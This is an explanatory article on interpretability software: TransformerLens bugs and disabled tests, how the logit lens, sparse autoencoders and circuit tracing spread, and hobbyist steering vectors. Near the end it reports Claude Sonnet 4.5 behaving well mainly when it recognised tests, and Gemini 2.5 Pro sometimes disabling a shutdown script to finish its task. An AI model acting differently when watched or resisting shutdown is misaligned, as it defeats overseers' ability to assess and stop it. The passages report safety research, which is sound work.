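TransformerLens also gives the typical size of harmless differences. With 32-bit numbers and the simplest implementation of attention, the largest difference between the library and Hugging Face is usually below 0.00005, and anything from 0.0001 up is suspicious. With a common 16-bit format, differences of up to 0.01 are normal, so comparing at 16 bits can hide bugs that would be noticeable at 32 bits.

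Once a contributor knows there is a bug, the guide recommends finding where it starts by switching off weight processing and comparing the two versions after the embedding, after each layer and at the logits. The first point where they disagree is the place to look. If the disagreement starts at the first layer, for example, the contributor may have forgotten to scale the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the input tokens. Google's Gemma models multiply each embedding by the square root of the number of values in it. With 2,304 values the factor is 48, so leaving this step out makes every embedding 48 times too small.

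A much less conspicuous bug came to light in TransformerLens in 2026. Many models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its attention vectors by an angle that depends on the position. Given the numbers (a, b, c, d), some models pair a with b and c with d, while others pair a with c and b with d. One piece of the library's attention code read the setting for this choice but never applied it, according to the project's code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. For models that pair neighbouring numbers, the attention values the library recomputed for its hooks were off by up to about 0.005.

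The bug was found when someone added GLM-4.7-Flash, a model that pairs neighbouring numbers. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same pairing by default, but its existing tests passed unchanged after the repair, so they apparently had not covered the bug. A single-token test could not have found it, because a lone token can attend only to itself regardless of the rotation. The guide recommends starting with one token because most bugs show up there, then trying five to ten, then longer texts.

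The error was 0.005, which is about a hundred times the usual rounding error at 32-bit precision but within the range that counts as normal in TransformerLens at 16-bit precision.

Sometimes a discrepancy comes from the original model's code. When contributors added IBM's Bamba to TransformerLens, the last token it generated differed from the one produced by Hugging Face's generation function. They found that TransformerLens exactly matched the model it wrapped. Hugging Face's code gave slightly different attention values depending on whether it reused saved results from earlier tokens or recalculated everything. In the small test model, that difference was larger than the gap between the two most likely tokens, so the model chose a different token.

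On Apple computers, TransformerLens runs on the CPU unless the user enables the GPU. TransformerLens' *Tests*, a guide for contributors, explains that this default protects against GPU calculations that silently diverge.

### The pass marks for a new model

Wrapping Hugging Face's models avoids many possible errors, but contributors can still make mistakes in the adapter for each type of model. Larson introduced a verification suite with version 3 of TransformerLens, and the project sets pass marks for new models.

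| What the suite checks | Pass mark | If the model scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Output compared with Hugging Face's | 100% | It fails |
| Hooks and gradients | 75%, including matching logits and loss | It fails |
| Weight processing | 75%, including matching logits and loss | It fails |
| Quality of generated text | 50% | It passes with a note |
| Image or audio input, where relevant | 75%, including a successful run | It fails |

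The unmodified model's output has to meet the strictest pass mark. This is reasonable, but an adapter is least likely to go wrong there, because a wrapped model gets its output from Hugging Face's own code. The hooks and processed weights, which are the parts interpretability researchers use, can fail up to a quarter of their checks and still pass, as long as the logits and the loss match. The guide advises contributors to read the individual scores as well as the final result.

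The passing score for generated text is lenient because low scores often don't come from bugs. Meta's translation model M2M100, for example, scored 38.6% even though its output matched Hugging Face's token for token, because the test didn't specify a target language. But a low score can also come from a bug that the stricter checks miss, such as a wrong setting for the beginning-of-sequence token.

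Many of these checks run on tiny models with the same design as the real one. Meyer suggested this in 2024 because even the smallest Llama model was too big for routine testing, while acknowledging that such tests would be less accurate. For example, a tiny version of GLM-4.7-Flash with random weights has passed, but the repository lists the real model, which has over 30 billion parameters, as still needing verification on bigger hardware. The tiny version can show that the adapter connects the right parts, but not whether small errors build up over the full model's many layers or how they affect features that only a trained model has.

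Some contributors also check that a test can fail. FalconMamba, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, has an extra normalisation step that most related models lack. With the step, TransformerLens' calculation differs from the original by about 0.0000002. The contributors wrote a test that removes the step and confirms that the difference rises above 0.001, so the ordinary comparison should catch the mistake if someone later deletes the step by accident.

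### The tests that TransformerLens switched off

The old loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, has less protection. By June 2026, TransformerLens' maintainers had switched off three whole files of end-to-end tests, which cover the older code for GPT-style models and two other kinds of transformer. In mid-May, the project's contributing page had no warning about this yet.

*Test Quarantines*, the project's list of skipped tests, gives the reason as "CI test pollution". CI, or continuous integration, automatically tests each proposed change, and pollution occurs when one test leaves something behind that alters the result of another. TransformerLens' tests share loaded models to save time, so a test that modifies the shared GPT-2 changes it for every later test. The maintainers suspect a problem with this kind of sharing or with the order in which Python loads the code. They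 describe the gap left by the skipped tests as significant and plan to switch the tests back on once they find the cause.

Smaller tests of the old code still run, but some of the skipped ones matter a lot to anyone moving an old experiment to version 3. The skipped tests include two that compare activation patching in the old and new systems. According to the contributing guide, anyone who changes one system should make the matching change in the other, because differences between them have been a steady source of bugs. Many published notebooks use the old function, and their owners may reasonably expect code in maintenance mode to be the stable part of the library.

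The project keeps its list of skipped tests public. Its rules forbid contributors from skipping a test just to get a change accepted, and each skipped test must be listed with a reason. A researcher who gets an odd result from the old code can check the list before spending a week investigating.

### Effects on published work

No one has documented a published finding that changed because of one of these faults. Dumas writes that the Transformers change caused silent bugs in "many interpretability experiments" but doesn't name any. The records of the rotation bug and of the earlier fix to word positions in Llama models list the affected models but no papers.

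This is only weak evidence that published work was unaffected. A maintainer who repairs a function doesn't know who has used it, and researchers who have finished a paper have little reason to rerun their experiments after every release. Many papers rely on a frozen copy of the code, which keeps its faults. Anyone who did rerun an experiment and got a different number would have to work out whether the library, the model or their own code was responsible.

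The damage may also have been modest in many cases. A steering vector that averages over one text in each batch is noisier than it should be, but it may still point in roughly the right direction. Rotation errors of 0.005 probably wouldn't change which attention head has the largest effect, unless two heads had very similar effects. The Transformers fault could do more harm in an experiment that steers a whole batch and reports the share of texts that changed. If only one text in 32 were steered, an effective vector would look useless. Researchers seldom publish methods that seem not to work, so the fault's main effect may have been to keep effective methods from being published.

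### Who does the work

In 2025, Meyer sought money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to finish the redesign that became TransformerLens 3. Meyer requested $10,000 for two months' pay and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor Meyer was mentoring. With the full goal of $30,000, Meyer could have managed the library for the rest of the year.

One supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, commented that more than 500 public GitHub repositories depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and from the safety organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The full funding goal therefore came to less than $60 per dependent repository. The count leaves out private code and may include abandoned projects.

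Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and paid for the two months. Nanda also declared a conflict of interest, having created the library and having projects that would benefit from the work, though not financially. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year. By then the new version was in public beta and supported about 90% of the ways people used the old one.

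Meyer then had to step back, and Larson took over in February 2026. The two had worked together in a previous job, where Meyer introduced Larson to the library. Larson had followed the redesign since the summer of 2025 and started contributing that autumn. Meyer had been recruited in a similar way, when Joseph Bloom, who develops the SAE library SAELens, asked in a chat in March 2024 whether Meyer might be interested.

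Both handovers worked, but they depended on somebody happening to know a capable engineer with time to spare. If Larson hadn't already been familiar with the redesign, it might have stalled when it was nearly finished. With so many projects depending on the code, another group would probably have forked it and carried on. But they would have had to learn why Meyer had built it that way, and users would have had to find out which copy to trust.

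Relying on one or two people also limits how carefully anyone checks the work. The TransformerLens release notes credit both changes in version 2.14.0 and the only change in 2.14.1 to Meyer, who was also the person best placed to review them.

A second person can catch mistakes that a contributor misses. In 2026, a contributor wrote code for TransformerLens to load saved files for the Jacobian lens, a method for interpreting a model's intermediate layers. The code looked for the number of prompts under the name `n_prompts`, but the original software stores it as `n_done`, so TransformerLens would have rejected genuine files. Larson's review led the contributor to correct the name. The contributor also rewrote a test to use the exact fields of a real file, because a test that shares the code's mistake can still pass.

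Larson has begun to use AI for some of the work. A single set of changes in 2026 added about a dozen model families and fixed the rotation bug, which was discovered during that work. The individual changes list Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Writing an adapter is now less of an obstacle, but somebody still has to verify the result on the models that people study. One of the new families is MiniMax-M2, which has more than 100 billion parameters, and its full-size versions still need a contributor with enough hardware to test them.

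## How a method spreads from one group to the rest of the field

A new interpretability method usually starts as one group's own code, written for one model. It spreads when someone publishes the code, makes it work on other models and explains it to beginners. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing spread this way at different speeds, starting in 2020, 2023 and 2025 respectively.

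### The logit lens

GPT-2 predicts the next token by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, which gives a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In 2020, a pseudonymous LessWrong user called nostalgebraist tried multiplying the activations from earlier layers by the same matrix, as if the model had stopped there. If h is the residual stream after some layer and W is the matrix, this "logit lens" computes

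logits = W × norm(h),

where norm is the normalisation that the model applies just before its final prediction.

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist used the lens on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. The early layers' guesses were often nonsense, but by the middle of the network they were usually close to the final answer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the model favoured "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". When the model had to repeat the unusual word "plasma" from earlier in a text, the right answer appeared only in the very last layers.

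The post came with a notebook that readers could run for free on Google's servers. Anyone who wanted to study a different model had to find the right matrix and normalisation step in that model's code. In May 2021, nostalgebraist published a second notebook covering models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, along with a variant of the lens that worked much better on some of them. Commenters also improved the analysis. The post had argued that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because the first layer's guesses already look far more like the output. Gurkenglas and algon33 suggested comparing each layer with the input as well, and on that measure the jump at the first layer was much smaller.

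Academic researchers then adopted the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites one paper that used it to study how models learn from examples in a prompt, and three that used it to read weight matrices directly. The tuned lens refines the logit lens by learning a separate correction for each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), gives the logit lens its own section, followed by the tuned lens and the newer Jacobian lens. *Week 1*, the opening page of a Northeastern University course on interpretability, lists nostalgebraist's post as required reading, and a teaching chapter from the university's Bau Lab introduces it as "an anonymous blog post".

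nnterp now has a ready-made function for the logit lens, so a user can apply it to any model the library supports. A library can also settle details that people who write the lens themselves have to decide. One is whether to include LayerNorm's learned scale, which TransformerLens 2 folds into the matrix and a hand-written lens can easily leave out.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike the logit lens, an SAE has to be trained, so when Anthropic published an influential study of SAEs in 2023, a newcomer who wanted to try the method on another model had a lot to build. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) divides this kind of work into four steps: collecting activations, learning features from them, working out what each feature stands for, and measuring how much each feature matters to the output.

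The second step alone can take a lot of computation. Activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers each. An SAE with 16,384 features needs a weight from each number to each feature and another one back, or about 75 million weights in total. Researchers often want an SAE for every layer. After training, they have thousands of unlabeled features.

Published sets of trained SAEs removed most of this work. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, and later that year Google DeepMind released a much larger collection, Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models. Bloom's library, SAELens, trains SAEs and loads existing ones. According to Decode Research's *SAELens* page, the library downloads an SAE when the user gives the name of a release and a layer. Another line of code turns activations into features. The activations can come from TransformerLens,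 nnsight or plain Hugging Face code, as long as they have the right size. GPT-2 users also have to check whether the SAE expects centred activations.

Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, gives each of the unnamed features a page with the texts that activate it most and a label written by a language model. Visitors can search for features and use them to steer a model without installing anything. Poché and colleagues' comparison of libraries lists SAELens as able to learn features but not interpret them, and Neuronpedia as the reverse, so the two complement each other.

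Neuronpedia's labels depend on choices that most visitors never see. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes adding a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Neuronpedia's usual labelling method gave the model's components generic descriptions such as "snippets of code". A new method designed for Python gave more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". Someone who saw only the first labels might have concluded that the components weren't very specialised.

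Hobbyists and independent researchers can now publish SAEs as well as use them. For example, the Hugging Face user dams2005 released *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a set of SAEs for an open reasoning model, in a format SAELens can load. The SAELens maintainers didn't have to train anything or approve the release.

### Circuit tracing

An SAE shows which features are active, but not how some features lead to others. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to show those connections. It replaces a model's MLP layers, the components that process each position separately, with transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using only a few active features. For a given prompt, the researcher can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the predicted token. The result is called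 an attribution graph.

In the best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph links features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". Such graphs are incomplete because transcoders reproduce the original layers imperfectly, and Anthropic says they only partially reveal the model's steps.

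At first, outsiders had to train the transcoders, write the code for the graph and build a way to view it themselves. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for GPT-2 Small. Its *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The researchers chose this task because Michael Hanna and two colleagues had worked out in 2023 how GPT-2 does it.

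On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for circuit tracing. Hanna built it with Mateusz Piotrowski in Anthropic's fellowship programme, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and Decode Research added an interface to Neuronpedia. A newcomer could type a prompt into the website and get an attribution graph, then group and label its features. Programmers could also change a feature's strength and see whether the output changed as the graph predicted. The graphs for Gemma 2 2B used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope.

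Because of that reuse, the release took far fewer resources, but the method also changed. Anthropic's research used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute directly to the output of every later MLP layer. Each Gemma Scope transcoder handles only one layer, so a graph made with them can show a chain of similar features in successive layers where Anthropic's version might show one feature. The number of steps in a public graph may therefore depend partly on the design of the transcoders.

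Other groups soon extended the library. The original graphs take the model's attention as given, so they can't show why one position attends to another. OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, added a second type of feature to cover attention, and by April 2026 Neuronpedia could generate graphs with both types for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for a type of transcoder that researchers at Meta had trained. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote a tool that uses a technique from biology to look for recurring patterns in the graphs.

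Circuit tracing became publicly available about two months after Anthropic described it. It could spread that quickly because Neuronpedia and the Gemma transcoders already existed. In 2020, there was no comparable platform to host the logit lens.

### Courses, notebooks and lists of problems

Beginners need guidance on how to use a tool as well as the software itself. TransformerLens supports many kinds of model, which makes its code hard to read, so its *Getting Started* page recommends starting with a demonstration notebook that implements only GPT-2 and uses the same activation names as the full library.

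Nanda published a long series of open problems around the beginning of 2023, including a January instalment on techniques, tools and automation. A list like this gives newcomers projects that an experienced researcher considers worthwhile, and notebooks give them working code to start from. SAELens has five tutorials that open in a free online notebook, including one that applies the logit lens to SAE features. Barez and colleagues published notebooks that reproduce important findings from the work they surveyed.

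ARENA is a course that trains people for technical work in AI safety through explanations and programming exercises. In 2026, one of its learners, Zach Goldfine, built a tool for replicating interpretability papers on other models. The user asks an AI coding agent to replicate a paper on a chosen model, then submits the result to a shared collection through a pull request. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts, on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues publicised it and planned to list on Neuronpedia the replications made with the tool.

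Building an interpretability tool is now reportedly "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". As a result, people have trouble finding what already exists. In April 2026, Neuronpedia opened a public directory of papers, tools and replications to help.

It is hard to tell how much teaching material has influenced what people study. A student who learns on GPT-2 Small finishes the course with working code, familiar results and some feeling for how that model behaves. Switching models means giving up part of this, so courses probably have some effect. But the students who choose such a course may already have wanted to do that kind of research.

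### How many people use the tools

The available figures all show growth in GitHub stars, which users give to projects as bookmarks. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* and *nnsight* listings give early figures for those two libraries, and SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* and *Neel Nanda* pages give later ones.

| Library | Date | Stars | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | May 2024 | 954 | 216 forks | Ecosyste.ms |
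| TransformerLens | February 2026 | About 3,000 | | SourcePulse |
| TransformerLens | April 2026 | | 19,775 downloads a week | Depscope |
| nnsight | Mid-2024 | 155 | 2,970 downloads a month; 2 dependent packages | Ecosyste.ms |
| nnsight | August 2025 | 626 | | SourcePulse |
| SAELens | Mid-2024 | 53 | 2,577 downloads a month; 2 dependent packages | Ecosyste.ms |
| SAELens | February 2026 | 1,220 | 22 pull requests in 30 days | SourcePulse |

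GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. In February 2026, OpenAI's Transformer Debugger had about 4,000 stars, more than TransformerLens, although OpenAI had not updated it for about a year. People seldom remove stars, and a famous company's projects attract many of them.

Downloads can overstate the number of users, because free online notebooks usually have to reinstall the library every session. Automatic tests may also reinstall it each time a developer changes some code. In mid-2024 SAELens and nnsight had similar monthly downloads, but nnsight had almost three times as many GitHub stars. The 500 or so public repositories that depended on TransformerLens in 2025 are better evidence that people built something with it, though that count gives abandoned student exercises the same weight as active research projects.

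The number of papers that use each library would be more informative, but reliable counts are hard to get. Some papers mention a library only in their code, and people who use a framework such as Murano may not also cite nnsight. Even an accurate count would not show whether a paper's results depend on the library or whether the researchers used it correctly.

### The models that people study

Several recent papers cite tool support as a reason for choosing a model. *Pando* (2026) tests whether interpretability methods can recover a decision rule that a model has learned, such as whether to approve something based on ten pieces of information. The researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, which they chose because it was quick to work with and compatible with Gemma Scope and the circuit-tracing library. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of bias in lending decisions, used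 Gemma 3 12B partly because SAEs were available for it, but mainly because Google had trained the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful stereotypes, which the researchers wanted to examine.

A model's popularity can become a reason to choose it again. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. Prominence in the field was one of the selection criteria, along with size, family and capability. Anyone who wants to compare a new method with others on the benchmark has a good reason to make it work on those four models first.

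There seems to be no count of how often each model is studied in mechanistic interpretability alone, but there are counts for neighbouring areas. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed interpretability research on how language models handle syntax. Google's BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and the four most-studied models for 62%. *Modelpedia* (2026) looked at papers from ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, and found a strong preference for the Llama, GPT and Mistral families.

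These counts show concentration, but they don't show that interpretability libraries caused it. Researchers were already studying BERT heavily before TransformerLens existed, and the review attributes BERT's popularity to its early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions. Ready-made SAEs may only affect which of several convenient models people pick. They probably matter more for SAE research, where researchers would otherwise have to train their own, than for activation patching, which works on any model a library can load.

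Concentrating research on the same model also has advantages. Goodfire could test circuit tracing on the greater-than task because earlier research on GPT-2 provided findings to compare its results with. If every group had studied a different model, it would be harder to tell whether an unexpected result came from a faulty method or an unusual model.

### Whether findings carry over

How much the concentration matters depends on whether a finding about one model holds for others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding this. He points out that even the claim that two models have "the same" circuit is ambiguous. It could mean that components do the same job, sit in the same place, develop at the same time in training, connect to other components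 in the same way, or have similar weights.

Trott tested two of these with attention heads that focus on the previous token. For a head h and a text of n tokens, the score was

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), with the sum running from i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. A score of 1 would mean that the head always looks exactly one token back. Trott computed this for four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine versions of each size. The versions differed in their random starting weights but learned from the same data. Their developers had also saved copies during training, which let Trott see when the heads appeared.

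The heads emerged at about the same time in all four sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score, though larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes. So a researcher who found such a head in one Pythia model could expect another to have one, but not necessarily in the same layer.

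This was an easy test, as Trott acknowledges. Looking one token back is simple and useful for almost any language model, and the largest Pythia in the study had only 410 million parameters. A complicated circuit may carry over less well. *MIB* warns that GPT-2 Small might work in qualitatively different ways from larger models trained on more data. Findings about GPT-2 may therefore be a poor guide to the models companies now sell.

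Shared tools make such comparisons easier. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt. The researchers had to repair and combine the original study's scattered code, but they could also run the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B because TransformerLens supported it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* likewise repeats its core analysis on a Llama and a Qwen model. Tool support may draw researchers to Gemma, but it also lets them check a result on other models if they make the effort.

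### What public tools can't reach

All of these libraries need a model's weights, and the companies with the strongest models don't publish theirs. Outsiders can send text to these models and read the replies, but they can't attach hooks or patch activations. *Modelpedia* reports that most of the ICLR findings based on looking inside a model or changing it came from open models. Research on closed ones was mostly limited to correlations between inputs and outputs.

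Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what access to a model's weights allows. Before releasing the model, Anthropic tested how often it behaved badly and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model was good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Hobbyists use the same basic steering method, and could have run the experiment themselves if they had had access to the model's weights.

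Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites this work as an example of the research it now wants to do. In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped aiming for a nearly complete explanation of how models work. Its statement, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, recommends starting with a safety problem, finding a measurable task that represents it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs but gave them a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. It still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

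Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented the change as a way to have more impact on today's models. One of the team's investigations, which didn't use the model's internals, looked at an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The researchers had started with this approach partly because methods that use internals take a lot of resources on a model of that size. Outsiders can use this approach too if they can read the model's reasoning.

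The new approach doesn't fit well with some of the public tools and teaching material. The team no longer considers GPT-2 Small a good default for research, since findings from it may not apply to current models, but beginners still learn on it. *Pando* and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* chose Gemma models partly for their SAEs, several months after the team announced its doubts. The choice may still have been reasonable, because both papers needed a model whose internals were accessible, and *Pando* tested whether such methods work.

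A commenter on the team's statement instead blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah for the field's concentration on ambitious methods. The commenter had left interpretability out of an earlier list of important safety problems. If the culture is the cause, SAEs might have attracted as much attention without SAELens or Neuronpedia. The effects of prestige and convenient software are difficult to separate, because people build tools for the methods of well-known researchers.

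Anthropic is still working on SAEs. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a new variant in *Circuits Updates*, a collection that the company asks readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The next month, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can describe and reason with, and a much larger amount of processing that it can't. Outsiders can look for something similar in an open model, as Goldfine did with emotion concepts. But if they don't find it, they can't tell whether Anthropic was wrong or only Claude works that way.

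## How hobbyists took up steering vectors

Hobbyists began steering downloaded models in 2023. By the summer of 2024 they were publishing vectors for more than a dozen models and working out their own ways to compute them.

### From GPT-2-XL to home computers

In May 2023, researchers described on LessWrong how to steer GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with only two short prompts. They ran the model on words with opposite meanings, such as "love" and "hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

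Somebody got the idea working in llama.cpp the same year, but only on a CPU. The experiment came up again in January 2024, when 9a9o (2024) asked in *Request* for features like those of the Brain Hacking Chip, a hobby project that steers with several prompts at once. 9a9o did not claim to understand the details but thought the method could double a user's control over a model. A llama.cpp project member, slaren, replied that programmers could already change activations through a callback, which works much like a hook, but that this would be very slow. Nobody took the request further, and an automatic rule closed it in April.

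In October 2023, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere published a paper on what they called representation engineering, which covers both reading traits such as honesty from a model's activations and changing those traits. Theia Vogel, a programmer, turned part of it into a small Python library called repeng and introduced the library in *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, an essay on the site vgel.me. Version 0.1.0 came out on 21 January 2024, according to piwheels' *repeng* page. On 18 February, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) recommended the essay to other developers in *Representation Engineering* and called its examples "very convincing".

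Version 0.2.0, released on 4 March, could save vectors in llama.cpp's file format. llama.cpp gained a way to load them that spring, so a user could make a vector in Python and apply it to a compressed copy of the model that fitted on a home computer. In June llama.cpp also got its own program for making vectors. According to the contributor's notes in llama.cpp's *Add `cvector-generator` example*, an early attempt produced a file that the software accepted as a vector, but the steered model wrote gibberish. *cvector-generator* (2024) dates the finished program to 15 June and a second method of calculation to 25 June. After that, llama.cpp's contributors mostly had to keep steering working as new models appeared, and they were still doing so in 2026 with Qwen 3.5.

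### How repeng makes a vector

Suppose a user wants to make Mistral 7B, the small open model in Vogel's essay, more cheerful. repeng's procedure has five steps.

1. The user writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait. One tells the model to pretend to be a cheerful person making statements about the world, and the other a gloomy person. Both end with the same unfinished sentence, such as "The Earth".
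2. The library runs the model on every prompt and saves the activation at the last token in each layer. At that point the model is about to continue the sentence in character.
3. For each pair i, it subtracts the gloomy activation from the cheerful one: dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻.
4. In each layer, it applies principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. This direction, v, becomes the layer's control vector.
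5. While the model writes, the library adds the vector to the residual stream in the chosen layers: h′ = h + cv. The user sets the coefficient c. A positive value should make the text more cheerful and a negative one gloomier.

Vogel made the unfinished sentences by cutting off each of about 300 simple facts at many points. The whole calculation took just over a minute. Vogel then steered 13 of the model's layers.

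Repeng took the facts and much of the wording for its prompts from the 2023 paper, along with some of its code, according to the library's package page. The paper explored several ways to make a vector, but Vogel used only PCA. Vogel also left out the reading half of the method, in which a researcher tracks a vector's strength at each token to see, for example, whether a model is lying. The paper focused mostly on safety questions, while Vogel made vectors for laziness, creativity and time travel.

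Hobbyists were drawn mainly to the coefficient, the number that sets how strongly a steering vector is applied and in which direction. Vogel made an honesty vector and asked Mistral what someone who was late for work because of a party should tell their boss.

| Coefficient | Mistral's suggestion |
|---|---|
| −2 | The sky was green, and a pencil was a secret weapon |
| −1.5 | The party was a work event |
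| −0.3 | An apology for staying late at a social gathering |
| 0 | An apology that blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
| 2 | An apology without an excuse |
| 3 | Endless repetition about a global pandemic |

Vogel got a lie much like the one at −1.5 by telling the model to pretend to be untruthful. But a prompt has no strength setting to adjust, and it is hard to see how rewording one would produce a lie that is slightly weaker or much more absurd. The table also shows the limits of this kind of demonstration, since it has only one reply at each setting, and the reply at −0.3 is arguably more honest than the one without steering.

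A vector's name can also be misleading. Vogel's self-awareness vector made Mistral talk about understanding human emotions, probably because the prompts mixed the two ideas. When Vogel asked whether a person who wanted to avoid prison had honest intentions, adding the honesty vector changed the model's answer to yes. Vogel left open why a vector made from prompts about the model's own behaviour affected its judgement of someone else.

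### How PCA can miss the trait

One weakness of the fourth step is that standard PCA software subtracts the average of all the points before looking for the direction of greatest variation. Here that average is the mean difference between cheerful and gloomy prompts, so subtracting it removes the most direct estimate of the trait.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for mood and one for sentence length, and three pairs of prompts gave the differences (4, 1), (5, −2) and (6, 1). Their average is (5, 0), which is purely mood. Subtracting it leaves (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1). These points vary more in the second number than in the first, so the first principal component is (0, 1). A user who added this vector would change sentence length but not mood.

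In *Two bugs in repeng*, the user bamdad reports an extreme case of this in real models. bamdad compared one fixed prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with prompts about many other words. Because the ocean prompt never changed, the differences varied only with the other words. At every layer, the resulting vector pointed in the same direction as the first principal component of the other prompts alone, and it had almost nothing to do with oceans. bamdad also split the data in half and made a vector from each half. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, where 1 means they point the same way. Averaging the differences instead gave a similarity of about 0.98.

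bamdad makes no claim about repeng's usual prompts, in which both halves of a pair vary. PCA subtracts the average there too, though, so the vector can capture the trait only if some pairs express it much more strongly than others. This may often be true. A sentence that stops after "The" leaves a lot of room for cheerfulness, while one that is nearly finished leaves little. It would explain why Vogel's vectors clearly did something.

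The second fault was in how the software calculated PCA. For activations with more than 500 dimensions, as in all the models people use with repeng, it used a faster, randomized method, and repeng didn't set the random seed. The same data therefore gave a different vector each time. The difference was too small to notice for strong traits, but for weak or abstract ones the similarity between runs was between 0.52 and 0.90. bamdad reported both faults and proposed a one-line fix for the second.

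Other users had improved the library before this. In July 2024 a contributor called r3ndd added an alternative form of PCA, listed as "more accurate" in the change log on Safety CLI's *Repeng* page. The old method stayed the default, so anyone who followed the essay's instructions still got it. The same release fixed training on models such as Llama 3, whose software fills out short texts on the right, so that the last position can hold filler instead of the last word.

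### Vectors for fiction

Many hobbyists wanted to use steering vectors for writing stories, where they found that models kept falling back on the same habits. One of them, jukofyork, complained mainly that grim characters kept redeeming themselves. jukofyork and a few others compared methods through the summer of 2024 in a long Hugging Face thread, *Control vector discussion*.

jukofyork used far more data than most. For each vector there were three sets of ten system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. One set asked for the trait, such as dark stories, another asked for its opposite, and a neutral set said little more than "You are an author." jukofyork combined each system prompt with 1,000 story ideas, which gave 3 × 10 × 1,000 = 30,000 recorded activations per layer. The files for 30 vectors across ten models took up nearly a terabyte. ChuckMcSneed, another regular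 on the thread, got by with about five examples, in which the wanted text was a model's writing that ChuckMcSneed had edited heavily by hand.

jukofyork thought that five couldn't be enough. PCA works from a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers in the activation varies together. Many large models at the time had 8,192 numbers per activation, so the matrix has about 34 million distinct entries. A reliable estimate needs at least roughly as many samples as there are numbers in the activation. With five samples, PCA can only pick a direction from the handful that those samples happen to span. jukofyork suggested a simple check, which was to leave out one of the five prompts at a time and see whether the vector changed much. But ChuckMcSneed was averaging instead of using PCA, and an average doesn't require the covariance matrix at all.

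The neutral prompts solved a different problem. Some of jukofyork's early vectors, made from two sets of prompts, had stopped a model from writing stories altogether. jukofyork explained this by comparing the prompts' effects to the hands of a clock. The centre is the model's neutral activation, one hand is the shift caused by asking for dark stories, and the other is the shift caused by asking for cheerful ones. At six o'clock the hands point in opposite directions, so moving from one tip to the other changes the stories from cheerful to dark. At twelve o'clock the hands point the same way and differ only in length, so moving between the tips makes the text more or less like a story, whatever its mood.

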